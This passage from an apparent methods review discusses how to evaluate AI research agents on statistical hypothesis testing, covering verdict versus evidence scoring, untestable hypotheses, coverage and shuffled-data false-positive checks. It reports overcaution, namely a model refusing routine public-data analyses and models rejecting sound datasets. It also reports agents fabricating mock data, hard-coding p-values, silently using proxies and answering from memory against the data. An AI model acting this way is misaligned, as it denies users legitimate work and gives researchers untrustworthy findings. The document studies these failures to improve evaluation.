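Another explanation is that verdicts come from prior knowledge. This fits the results on the five multivariate hypotheses, which are all true textbook findings. On these, single-model baselines reach up to 92% on verdicts and 0% on evidence. BioDSA-1K provides more direct evidence. When a CodeGen agent's only script fails, it has no results to interpret, yet the agents answered True or False in about 13% of those cases.

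A third explanation is that the evidence score partly measures whether the agent saved its results in the required format. Stoffl and colleagues reran the local version of VERITAS with outlines drawn by experts. Evidence accuracy fell from 63.4% to 46.9%, and on brain tumours from 36.7% to 13.0%, even though more accurate outlines should not make the statistics worse and many of the brain tumour hypotheses don't need outlines. Stoffl and colleagues suggest that the different data format may have caused problems. Far fewer brain tumour runs reached a verdict (at most 82 of 300, down from about 206), which is why overall verdict accuracy on finished runs rose. Most of the drop in evidence accuracy therefore probably came from runs that broke down, and the models' statistical ability had not changed.

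Format problems also seem to affect the GPT-5.2 team. Of its 300 brain tumour runs, about 33 did not finish, but 148 had the wrong evidence label, so at least 115 runs reached a verdict and still received a wrong label. On 11 of the 13 brain tumour hypotheses where the team's most common label was wrong, that label was "invalid". One example is the hypothesis that a chemical change to the MGMT gene is associated with longer survival after accounting for age and surgery. In a run that Stoffl and colleagues document, the agents fitted a sound survival model to 378 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.71 with p = 0.023, and the label was "supported". Over the ten runs in the main results, the most common verdict was also yes, but the most common label was "invalid".

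The 0% on multivariate hypotheses is suspicious for the same reason. With GPT-5.2, the four baselines that write code made 200 attempts at these five hypotheses and got no correct labels. The same model got 8 correct labels in 50 attempts in VERITAS, so it seems unlikely that it never fitted a correct regression in the other 200. Prior knowledge and format problems could each explain the combination of 92% and 0%, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. The code release includes the files from every run, so someone could check how many "invalid" results contain a correct regression.

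An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting unreadable evidence separately from wrong evidence. A person should also read a sample of the unreadable results before anyone concludes that the agent can't do the statistics.

### Diagnostic rates

Stoffl and colleagues also report how often specific failures occur. The table gives the rates for both versions of VERITAS and two of the GPT-5.2 baselines.

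| Diagnostic | Out of | VERITAS, GPT-5.2 | VERITAS, local | One script, ready-made table | Up to three rounds of coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | yes verdicts | 20.0% | 7.2% | 34.7% | 14.8% |
| False refutation | "refuted" labels | 12.6% | 24.2% | 15.3% | 11.7% |
| Significance without a valid p-value | not stated | 0.4% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Fabricated data | not stated | 3.6% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
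| Hard-coded threshold | not stated | 15.0% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| All four core statistics saved | all runs | 86.6% | 77.3% | 82.8% | 70.5% |

**Overclaim** is a yes verdict when the run's own statistics do not justify the label "supported". Measuring it requires no answer key, so users could also do so on new research questions. But they need to consider the rate alongside the number of yes verdicts, because an agent that never answers yes can't overclaim. With local models, the single model that follows VERITAS's phases has an overclaim rate of only 3.8%. Its verdict accuracy on the brain tumour hypotheses is 26.2%, and most of those hypotheses are true, so it must have answered yes very rarely.

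**Significance without a valid p-value** means a yes verdict when the p-value is missing or is 0.05 or higher. Comparing this rate with the overclaim rate shows what kind of overclaims an agent makes. The GPT-5.2 team has a rate of 0.4% and an overclaim rate of 20.0%, so nearly all its overclaims must have had a significant p-value. Their label was not "supported" because it was "invalid" or because the effect was in the wrong direction. The results for individual hypotheses suggest that "invalid" was the usual reason. The team's most common verdict was yes on 29 hypotheses, and all 29 verdicts were right. The most common label was "supported" for 24 of these and "invalid" for the other five. Most of the 20.0% is probably correct answers with statistics that the software could not use. The script with the ready-made table is more worrying, because many of its yes verdicts had no significant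 p-value.

**False refutation** is a "refuted" label that disagrees with the key. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the local team's high rate to weaker code, which produced null results for hypotheses that the data support. For 18 hypotheses, the GPT-5.2 team's most common label was "refuted", and it disagreed with the key on two of them. The key for one of the two, glioma_20, is probably wrong.

**Fabricated data** means the code generated random or mock values in place of measurements. The software scans the code for this and separately counts harmless uses of random numbers, such as bootstrap resampling. The local version of VERITAS has by far the highest rate of fabricated data. Stoffl and colleagues argue that the scans penalize VERITAS for attempting the hardest hypotheses, where the baselines take shortcuts. The difficulty of those hypotheses may explain why the code failed, but it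 doesn't make invented measurements less serious.

The paper defines "hard-coded threshold" in two conflicting ways. The main text describes models that write in a p-value instead of computing it, which would be fabrication. The formal definition covers any code that contains the 0.05 significance threshold, which the software detects by searching for a text pattern. A script that computes a p-value and checks whether it is below 0.05 meets the formal definition even though it does what the plan requires, so the GPT-5.2 team's 15.0% rate is not evidence of misconduct.

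The **core statistics** are the type of test, the group sizes, the effect size and the p-value. A run that saves all four is easier to check, but the statistics can all come from the wrong analysis.

### Sound arithmetic, wrong analysis

The runs that adjusted for tumour grade tested glioma_02, the hypothesis that brain tumours without an IDH mutation have larger contrast-enhancing areas than tumours with one. The effect is one of the strongest in the VERITAS bank. In a random pair with one tumour from each group, the tumour without the mutation would have the larger area about 85% of the time. Stoffl and colleagues examined five runs by the GPT-5.2 team, and all five failed.

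One run ended after six attempts without reaching a verdict. Its code was statistically valid, but the software rejected the results file because it listed both IDH status and tumour grade as predictors. The plan listed IDH status as the only predictor and grade as an adjustment variable.

The other four runs fitted this model:

log(1 + enhancing volume) = a + b × IDH status + c × grade

The coefficient for IDH status was −0.137 (95% confidence interval −0.643 to 0.368), and the agents concluded that there was no significant association. Both the calculation and the interpretation were correct.

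The mistake was adjusting for grade. Adjustment is useful when a third variable is a confounder, meaning that it influences both things being compared. Age, for example, can affect both which treatment patients receive and how long they live. Here, grade is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, so comparing only tumours of the same grade removes most of the difference the hypothesis is about. It also leaves few tumours to compare, since only 28 of 395 grade 4 tumours have the mutation and only 10 of 56 grade 2 tumours lack it.

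The adjusted model tests whether IDH status makes a difference among tumours of the same grade, which is a legitimate question. The GPT-5.2 team could fit this model, since it was usually right on the hypothesis that explicitly asks for grade adjustment, but it did not recognise when the model was appropriate. The team's most common verdict was also wrong on the three other hypotheses that compare tumour measurements by IDH status across all grades without mentioning adjustment. The same mistake may explain those errors, but Stoffl and colleagues analyze only glioma_02.

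The verdict agrees with the run's own statistics, so comparing the two would not have revealed this error. Checking the verdict against the answer key does reveal it, but an evaluator has to read the plan and code to find the cause. Stoffl and colleagues suggest that agents should draw a diagram of causes and effects before choosing adjustment variables. An evaluator could score that diagram separately and identify the mistake before any code runs.

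### Where P-Bench runs go wrong

Miao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They inspected one run per task from Fisher-R1-7B and from its base model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B.

| Outcome on 425 tasks | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | Fisher-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 124 | 212 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| Wrong choice of method | 50 | 29 |

Of Fisher-R1's 213 failures, 78 came from a badly specified model or design, including the 29 that used the wrong method. Another 65 came from poor handling of outliers, missing values or other data problems. Miao and colleagues found no case in which Fisher-R1 analyzed the right data with the right model and still got the wrong p-value. An evaluator who only reruns an agent's code to check its numbers would therefore miss these modeling and data-handling errors.

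Fisher-R1 learned in two stages. It first imitated successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on simulated tasks with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × closeness of the p-value + 0.1 × correct conclusion

Closeness is exp(−|difference in z|), which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the p-values move apart. The reward is zero if the run is missing reasoning, code or a readable answer. In the web server task, the p-values from the right test (0.0184) and the t-test (0.0712) are 0.55 apart on the z scale. An agent that used the t-test would therefore get 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52, even though its conclusion would be wrong. This partial reward gives the agent something to improve on, whereas a reward for the conclusion alone would be zero.

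The biggest change was that far more runs produced a usable answer, as operational failures fell from 43.5% of tasks with Qwen to 8.5% with Fisher-R1. Among runs without an operational failure, the share using the wrong method fell from about 21% to 7%. On tasks that call for a Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. Fisher-R1 solved 118 tasks that Qwen had failed, but the net gain was 88, so it must have failed 30 that Qwen had solved. It also remained weak on data with deliberately added errors, where its success rate was 23.1%, compared with 57.2% on clean data.

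Miao and colleagues' claim that Fisher-R1 shrinks the gap between Raw and Strict holds on easy tasks but not on hard ones. On easy tasks, the gap for the 14B version is 23 points, compared with 37 for the Qwen model it was trained from. On hard tasks, the gap grew from 28 points to 33. Both scores rose, but the model improved more at reaching the right conclusion than at reproducing the p-value. The experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding p-values, because none of the versions compared was trained with a reward for conclusions alone.

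### Did the evidence determine the verdict?

An agent can reach the right verdict and produce the right evidence without basing the verdict on that evidence. For example, it could compute a correct p-value, ignore it and answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show that no score based on a single run can rule this out. Two agents could behave identically on the original data, and so receive the same score, even if only one of them would change its answer if the data changed.

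Zhang and Li therefore change the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and made altered versions of each dataset. In one version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In another, they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. A preregistered statistic confirmed that each change had worked. A correct answer earns credit for what they call evidence-grounded accuracy only if two further conditions hold:

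1. When the evidence is gone, the agent changes its answer or states that the data can't decide.
2. When the evidence is reversed, the agent switches to the newly supported answer.

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data at all, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". Answers reached by elimination are a particular problem with multiple-choice questions. Zhang and Li also found that hiding the gene names made agents much more likely to follow reversed evidence, which suggests that prior knowledge competes with the data.

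This is stronger evidence for the prior-knowledge explanation than the VERITAS scores, but it comes from only 18 questions. The second condition is also debatable. If a dataset contradicts a well-established fact about cells, a careful scientist may suspect a labelling error instead of accepting the result. An agent that reported this suspicion and kept the established answer would get no credit.

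Agents can also fail to use evidence that should have corrected them. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave seven LLMs simulated gene networks with a hidden fault. The models could run experiments, and then had to name the fault and restore the network to health. On the medium-difficulty networks, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 but named the fault in only 55%. Where experiments could separate the true fault from an alternative, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

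Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models complete experiment logs. When the logs included the result expected under each possible fault, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. This may explain why interpretation looks easy in much of VERITAS. A significance test already specifies what the data should look like if there is no effect, and the agents' instructions specify which p-values justify a yes. Agents that have to work out what their hypothesis predicts may do worse.

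An agent's written explanation can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) examines 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known method for telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In one attempt, the agent correctly rejected a false claim that the researchers had planted, but then chose its own measure and defended it with three claims that its tables contradicted. In eight of the 28 attempts, the result looked right but rested on reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The paper recommends separate scores for the outcome, the explanation and the agent's honesty about its evidence.

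*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in the reasoning itself. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and marked the connections between steps. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of the runs they analyzed, the agent collected evidence that it did not use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

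The labelling appears reliable. On a sample of 25 runs, the model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scores based only on outcomes can't be used to detect these failures, and that a correct answer reached this way is weak evidence of how the agent will do on new problems.

It is less clear how much the failures affect accuracy. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, including those on which the best agents scored almost perfectly. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where agents did much worse, they ignored evidence in 60% of runs. Some of the unused evidence may have been unnecessary, such as a routine check that came out as expected. Before scoring agents on these patterns, an evaluator should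 use tasks with an answer key to check whether runs that show the patterns are wrong more often than runs that don't.

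## Hypotheses the data cannot settle

Sometimes the right answer is that the dataset can't show whether the hypothesis is true. There are four common reasons, and a researcher would respond differently to each, so the agent should report which one applies.

| Reason | Example | What the agent should return | What might settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed variable is missing | The heart dataset has no blood pressure readings | "Untestable", and the name of the missing variable | A dataset that includes it |
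| The sample is too small | 13 brain tumours of one kind against 86 of another | "Inconclusive", with the effect size, its confidence interval and the sample size needed | More patients |
| The analysis crashed | A survival model stops with an error | "Failed", with the error message and no verdict | Repairing the code and running it again |
| Valid analyses conflict | The PTEN result might be significant with one reasonable set of covariates but not with another | "Depends on the analysis", with each result and the choice behind it | A reason to prefer one analysis, or new data |

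When information is missing, the agent should ask for it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training examples in which the model declines to answer, then names the missing information or asks a question to get it. Asking suits the blood pressure case because the user may have the readings in another file.

When the sample is too small, the agent can work out how many more patients the study needs. In the brain tumour example, detecting a medium-sized difference with a power of 0.80 would require about 36 tumours of the rarer kind and 240 of the other, if the ratio stayed the same.

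Conflicts between valid analyses are the hardest to detect, because an agent that runs only one analysis cannot find them. They may be common, since *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) reports that it is trivial to generate conflicting but plausible hypotheses from one dataset. A conflict shows that the data cannot settle a hypothesis only if both analyses are defensible. In the web server task, the t-test and the rank test disagreed because the t-test was the wrong choice, so the data could still settle the question.

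### Can a crash earn credit?

In VERITAS, "invalid" is the correct label for the five untestable hypotheses, but the software also assigns it when an analysis fails. An agent can therefore overlook the missing variable, write code that crashes, and get full credit.

On all three untestable heart hypotheses, including the one about the left atrium, the local models' most common verdict was "no". A user would have read this as a finding about patients, but the evaluator counted the outcome as correct because the label was "invalid". The agents' instructions contributed to the problem because they provide no verdict for a missing variable. In the last phase of a run, the agents can only choose yes, no or inconclusive, and they may choose "inconclusive" only for a non-significant result from an underpowered study.

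Stoffl and colleagues also count the runs that entered each phase, which gives a rough limit on how many runs stopped deliberately. With local models, 36 of the 640 runs never got past planning. Badly formatted plans explain 16 of these, so the agents declared a hypothesis untestable in at most 20 runs.

| 50 runs on untestable hypotheses | Local models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credited as correct | 37 (74%) | 50 (100%) |
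| Returned a verdict anyway | 16 | 9 |
| Stopped deliberately, at most | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |

These limits assume that no badly formatted plan was a failed attempt to declare the hypothesis untestable. Even without that assumption, the GPT-5.2 team got credit for nine runs in which it went on to give a verdict.

Nearly all the single-model baselines also scored 100% on these untestable hypotheses, and the lowest scored 98%, so these scores no longer separate the systems. One of those baselines never runs code, and its evidence accuracy on testable hypotheses is 0%, which suggests the software labels all its runs "invalid". If so, it would get 100% on the untestable hypotheses whatever it answered. Giving credit only when a system deliberately stops would probably separate the systems again.

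A better rule would give credit only when the agent states that the hypothesis is untestable and names what is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel. When a task calls for the agent to hold back, the agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification. In 17.8% of runs on such tasks, the agent took no harmful action but did not say that there was a problem, and these runs count as failures.

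### Non-verifiable hypotheses in BioDSA-1K

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 100 hypotheses that the data could neither support nor reject, which they created by pairing claims from some papers with unrelated datasets from others. The agents that write a single block of code recognised 63% of these hypotheses as inconclusive with GPT-4o and 57% with o3-mini. ReAct-Reasoning, which plans first and can revise its analysis, recognised 92% with o3-mini.

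Crashes complicate these scores too, because the single-block agents answered "Non-verifiable" about 87% of the time when their code failed. If the GPT-4o agent's code crashed on 23% of the 100 hypotheses, the overall rate for that type of agent, crashes alone would account for about 20 of its 63 correct answers. It would then have recognised as non-verifiable only about 56% of the hypotheses for which its code ran.

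The missing data may even have caused the crash, since code that asks for a nonexistent column stops with an error. An agent deserves credit if it reads the error, checks the column names and concludes that the variable is absent, but not if it answers "Non-verifiable" after any error. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the label alone.

Pairing claims with unrelated datasets also makes the test fairly easy, because a claim about one cancer and a dataset about another often don't share even basic terms. In practice, a dataset is more likely to cover the right disease but lack one measurement.

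### Substitutes for the missing variable

An agent can also replace the missing variable with a related one, called a proxy. One untestable VERITAS hypothesis is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have lower global longitudinal strain than healthy people. Strain measures how much the heart muscle shortens lengthwise during a beat, and agents can't calculate it from the outlines. They can calculate ejection fraction, which also reflects how well the heart contracts and is far lower in these patients. An agent that tested ejection fraction instead would get a tiny p-value and answer yes. The hypothesis is very likely true, but comparing ejection fractions does not test it.

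VERITAS's planning instructions forbid proxies unless the hypothesis allows them. Agents still used some proxies when Stoffl and colleagues added a critic to the planning phase.

An evaluator should treat a silent substitution as an error even if the verdict is right. An agent that reports that strain is unavailable and offers the ejection fraction result as a separate finding should get full credit for recognising that the hypothesis can't be tested. The evaluator also has to compare the plan with the hypothesis, because comparing the code with the plan won't reveal a proxy that was already in the plan.

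Some substitutions are standard practice. Another VERITAS hypothesis uses left ventricular volume divided by body surface area. The dataset doesn't record body surface area, but a standard formula estimates it from height and weight. The answer key should list any such substitutes that the evaluator accepts.

### Samples that are too small

GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict on VERITAS's six underpowered controls in 53 of the 54 runs that finished (98%), and local models did so in 27 of 50 (54%). If unfinished runs count as wrong, the figures fall to 88% and 45%.

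The local models' most common verdict was wrong on only one of the six claims, that body weight correlates with ejection fraction among 60 people. They usually answered "no", although the statistical power was only 0.65.

The agents' instructions specify when to call a result inconclusive, so these results measure how well the agents follow a rule more than how well they understand statistical power. An agent without those instructions might do much worse.

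Stoffl and colleagues also rescored all the runs with "underpowered" merged into "refuted". Evidence accuracy rose by 3.6 points for local models and 1.7 points for GPT-5.2. They conclude that keeping the two labels separate lowers accuracy only slightly, but the change could hardly have been large, because "underpowered" is the correct label for only 5 of the 59 testable hypotheses.

### Answering "inconclusive" when the data are clear

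Agents can also make the opposite error and hedge when the data do settle the hypothesis. On VERITAS's reversed-direction hypotheses, GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict in only 59% of finished runs, compared with 80% for local models. Evidence accuracy was almost the same (77.5% and 76.7%), so weaker statistics don't explain the gap. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5.2 hedging more often.

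The choice of test could explain some of the "inconclusive" verdicts. Suppose an agent uses a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the claimed direction, to check whether patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction than healthy people. Since the patients' ejection fraction is far lower, the p-value will be close to 1. The agents plan with a smaller effect size than the evaluator uses, so their instructions would lead them to answer "inconclusive" where the evaluator's rule would give "refuted", the usual label for these hypotheses. The saved p-values would show whether this happened.

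Newer models also reject good data. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, gave eight models real biology datasets, some with defects the researchers added. Each model also received eight sound datasets with the same instructions. The models accepted the sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra accepted one dataset and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Eight datasets per model is a small sample, and some rejections may have concerned genuine but minor flaws, since real data are rarely perfect. Still, a researcher who relied on Astra to check data would have to investigate many false alarms.

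Some science benchmarks add an "insufficient information" option, but what it measures depends on the answer key. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) scores an agent on BixBench, a set of computational biology questions, with and without the option "Insufficient information to answer". Because both versions use the same questions, each question presumably has a substantive correct answer. If so, choosing the option is always wrong, and it can only measure unnecessary hedging, although the paper describes it as a test of whether the agent recognises when the data are insufficient. The successor, *BixBench3* (2026), tests a different ability by grading 138 outputs from agents that carry out whole computational studies.

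### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

An agent may recognise that a question cannot be answered and still give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including science questions with the necessary background removed. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the versions they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then made up the missing details and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

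Those models are now old, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training can reduce the problem, but it has not disappeared. Huang and colleagues looked at 425 analyses in which an agent had fully identified a problem with the data or method. In 126 of them (30%), the conclusion received only half credit for reflecting the limits of the analysis. The share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

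An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the agent noticed the problem and whether it accounted for the problem in its verdict. A user who reads only the verdict will miss a warning in the middle of a long log.

### Testing each hypothesis in two versions

An agent that always answers "untestable" gets a perfect score on a set of untestable hypotheses. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving every task in two versions, one the agent should carry out and one with a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

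Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% but made different errors. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 65.4% of the others, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Across all the models, pairs in which the agent lacked a suitable tool were the easiest (67% correct), and pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest (28%). The conflicts were between records, such as two different dates for one document, so the result may not apply to conflicting statistical analyses.

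The same design would work for scientific hypotheses. For the hypothesis "taller people weigh more", the evaluator could give the agent the full heart dataset in one run and a copy without the weight column in another. The evaluator could also remove patients to make the test underpowered, then recompute the answer key. Removing patients works only for modest effects. The difference in ejection fraction between patients with dilated cardiomyopathy and healthy people, for example, would remain significant with five people in each group.

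### Precision, recall and coverage

The next table shows two invented agents on 100 hypotheses. The data settle 80 of them and can't settle the other 20.

| Hypotheses | Verdict | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the data settle | Correct yes or no | 70 | 54 |
| | Wrong yes or no | 6 | 2 |
| | Inconclusive | 4 | 24 |
| 20 that the data can't settle | Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| | Yes or no | 12 | 2 |

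Low recall for "inconclusive" means the agent answers questions the data can't settle, and low precision means it calls hypotheses inconclusive when the data are clear.

Coverage is the share of all hypotheses that get a yes or no answer. Evaluations should report it alongside the accuracy of those answers, because an agent can usually raise that accuracy by answering only the easy hypotheses.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
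|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 72% |
| Recall for "inconclusive" | 40% | 90% |
| Precision for "inconclusive" | 67% | 43% |
| Coverage | 88% | 58% |
| Accuracy of yes and no verdicts | 80% | 93% |

Agent A has higher overall accuracy, but agent B's definite answers are more likely to be correct. If the agents also report their confidence, the evaluator can compare them at equal coverage, for example by scoring only each agent's 58 most confident answers.

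Claude Fable 5's results in DISCERN show why coverage matters. It had the highest score of any model for verifying analyses, 83.8, but completed only 57% of those tasks. It refused the rest, although they were routine analyses of public data. When Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's results for the refused tasks, the combined score was 79.1, lower than the 81.7 Opus scored by itself. These two scores differ only on the tasks Fable completed, so Opus must have done better on those tasks. Refusals like these need their own category because they are not judgements about the data.

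### Putting a cost on each error

Whether agent A or B is better depends on how much harm each error does. Let a needless "inconclusive" cost 1 point and a mistaken yes or no cost m points. A mistaken answer here is either a wrong yes or no, or any yes or no on a hypothesis that the data can't settle. Agent A makes 18 such mistakes and B makes 4:

cost of A = 18m + 4

cost of B = 4m + 24

| Cost of a mistaken yes or no | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
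|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 | A |
| 5 | 94 | 44 | B |

The ranking changes when m is about 1.4. Someone choosing which of several hundred ideas to check with a cheap follow-up experiment might prefer A, while someone deciding whether to change a patient's treatment would want B. The evaluator can publish the five counts for each agent so that readers can apply their own weights.

The value of m doesn't always affect which team does better. By majority vote on the 59 testable VERITAS hypotheses, the GPT-5.2 team gave 3 mistaken definite answers and 7 needless "inconclusive" verdicts. The local team gave more of both, 5 and 11, so it does worse at any value of m. Counting its three "no" verdicts on the untestable heart hypotheses would raise its mistaken answers from 5 to 8.

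The agent also needs to know the costs before it starts. Suppose the data do settle the matter and the agent thinks that "yes" is correct with probability q. Answering yes has an expected cost of m(1 − q), while "inconclusive" costs 1. The agent should therefore answer yes only if:

q > 1 − 1/m

When m is 5, an agent has to be more than 80% sure before giving a verdict. When m is below 2, the threshold is below 50%, so the agent should always give its best guess. If the evaluator doesn't state the penalties, an agent may lose points for being more or less cautious than the evaluator had in mind, even if its statistics are sound.

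## Measuring false positives on data that contain no effect

A mistaken yes can send researchers after an effect that doesn't exist. To estimate how often an agent makes this mistake, an evaluator needs many hypotheses that are certainly false, and hand-written test sets contain few of them (VERITAS has four no-effect controls). The usual solution is to make datasets that contain no effect, run the agent on each of them and count the yes verdicts:

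false positive rate = yes verdicts / runs on data with no effect

Research agents rarely include this kind of check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that few of them test whether a finding still holds when the data are changed, and that their studies often have no explicit null hypothesis.

### How to remove the effect

Suppose the hypothesis is that taller people weigh more. If the evaluator shuffles the weight column, each person gets somebody else's weight. The column keeps its average and its extreme values, but any remaining link between height and weight is due to chance. There are several versions of this idea:

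| Method | What disappears | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every column separately | All relationships between columns | The values in each column |
| Shuffle only the outcome | Relationships between the outcome and the other columns | Relationships among the other columns |
| Assign an imaginary treatment at random | Nothing, but the new treatment has no effect | The whole original dataset |
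| Simulate the data | Anything the evaluator leaves out | Whatever the evaluator programs |

Shuffling every column can produce absurd records, such as a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years, and an agent that notices them may become more cautious than usual. Shuffling only the outcome avoids most of these records. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this in an audit of language model errors. It shuffles which questions the model got wrong and leaves the labels that describe each question in place, so the group sizes and the number of errors stay the same.

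Even a sound two-sided test at the 0.05 level will be significant in 5% of these shuffled datasets. If the hypothesis names a direction, half of those results will point the wrong way, so only 2.5% of the datasets should lead to a yes. The evaluator should reshuffle the data for every run, because one shuffled dataset may contain a strong association by chance, and ten runs on it would count that association ten times.

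### Sanity checks on eleven datasets

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* applies this method to 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered with a score from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

For each dataset, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column separately. Each run also included one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst's answer:

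- extra columns of irrelevant data
- generic column names, such as "feature1"
- column names swapped among the columns
- an opening statement that the answer is probably yes
- an opening statement that the answer is probably no

The swapped names are the least harmless of these, since an analyst who trusts the names will test the wrong variables.

The first test, the Yes check, is whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 100 scores at random from the 100 real-data scores, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times. The dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are at or below 50.

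The second test, the Overlap check, is whether the agent answers differently on real and shuffled data. The researchers smoothed each set of 100 scores into a curve and measured the area that the two curves share:

overlap = ∫ min(real(x), shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

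| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | both |
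| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | neither |
| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | neither |
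| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | neither |
| Does children's copying of the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | neither |

A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes to any of the 11 questions, including the six that failed at least one check.

Shuffling also reveals answers that come from memory, because an agent that remembers the published finding will answer yes even when the data no longer support it. On the question about instructors, the agent averaged 7.2 on shuffled data, so memory alone can't explain its 69.9 on the real data.

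The average score on shuffled data was below 50 for every question, but the results table doesn't give the false positive rate, which is the share of shuffled runs that scored above 50. The researchers traced most of these false positives to two errors. The agent either misread high p-values, as in the affairs example described earlier, or ran several tests and relied on the most favourable one. On shuffled chimpanzee data, for example, sex had a p-value of 0.012, but age (0.308) and help (0.144) were not significant, and nothing was significant in a second model. The agent still answered 60. This error is more likely here because the question asks about three factors at once. If one significant factor is enough for a yes, three independent tests at the 0.05 level will produce a false positive 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

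For the class-size question, the scores on real and shuffled data overlap heavily because the real-data scores varied widely (standard deviation 19.9) and some were low. The agent's average on shuffled data was only 17.3, lower than for most of the questions that passed both checks, so it was not unusually prone to see an effect in noise. The problem therefore seems different from the one the researchers describe, a yes that may not be grounded in the data. The cut-off also matters, since the class-size question would pass at 0.3 and the mortgage question would fail at 0.1.

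The agent may be right even if it fails both checks, because "no" may be the correct answer. The checks also can't detect a missed effect. The original capuchin study reported that location mattered more than group size, yet the agent averaged 29.9. The scale has no separate place for "the data can't settle this", so a low score may mean that the hypothesis is refuted or that the evidence is weak.

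To find out how the checks respond to a known amount of signal, the researchers simulated new outcomes for each dataset. They fitted a regression, used its predictions as the signal and added random noise:

noise variance = signal variance × (1 − s) / s

Here s is the share of the variation that the signal explains. The noise variance is nine times the signal variance at s = 0.1 and 99 times at s = 0.01. With pure noise, all 11 datasets failed both checks, as they should. As s rose to 0.01 and then 0.1, the overlap fell and the scores generally rose, but the scores fell for the questions about affairs and reading speed, where the signal contradicts the hypothesis.

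The researchers then replaced the shuffled data with simulated data in which the variables explained only 1% of the outcome (s = 0.01). The soccer and mortgage questions no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer yes on these data too. Evaluators with a smallest effect of interest can use this version to check whether an agent's yes indicates more than a nonzero effect.

### Simulated data with a known signal

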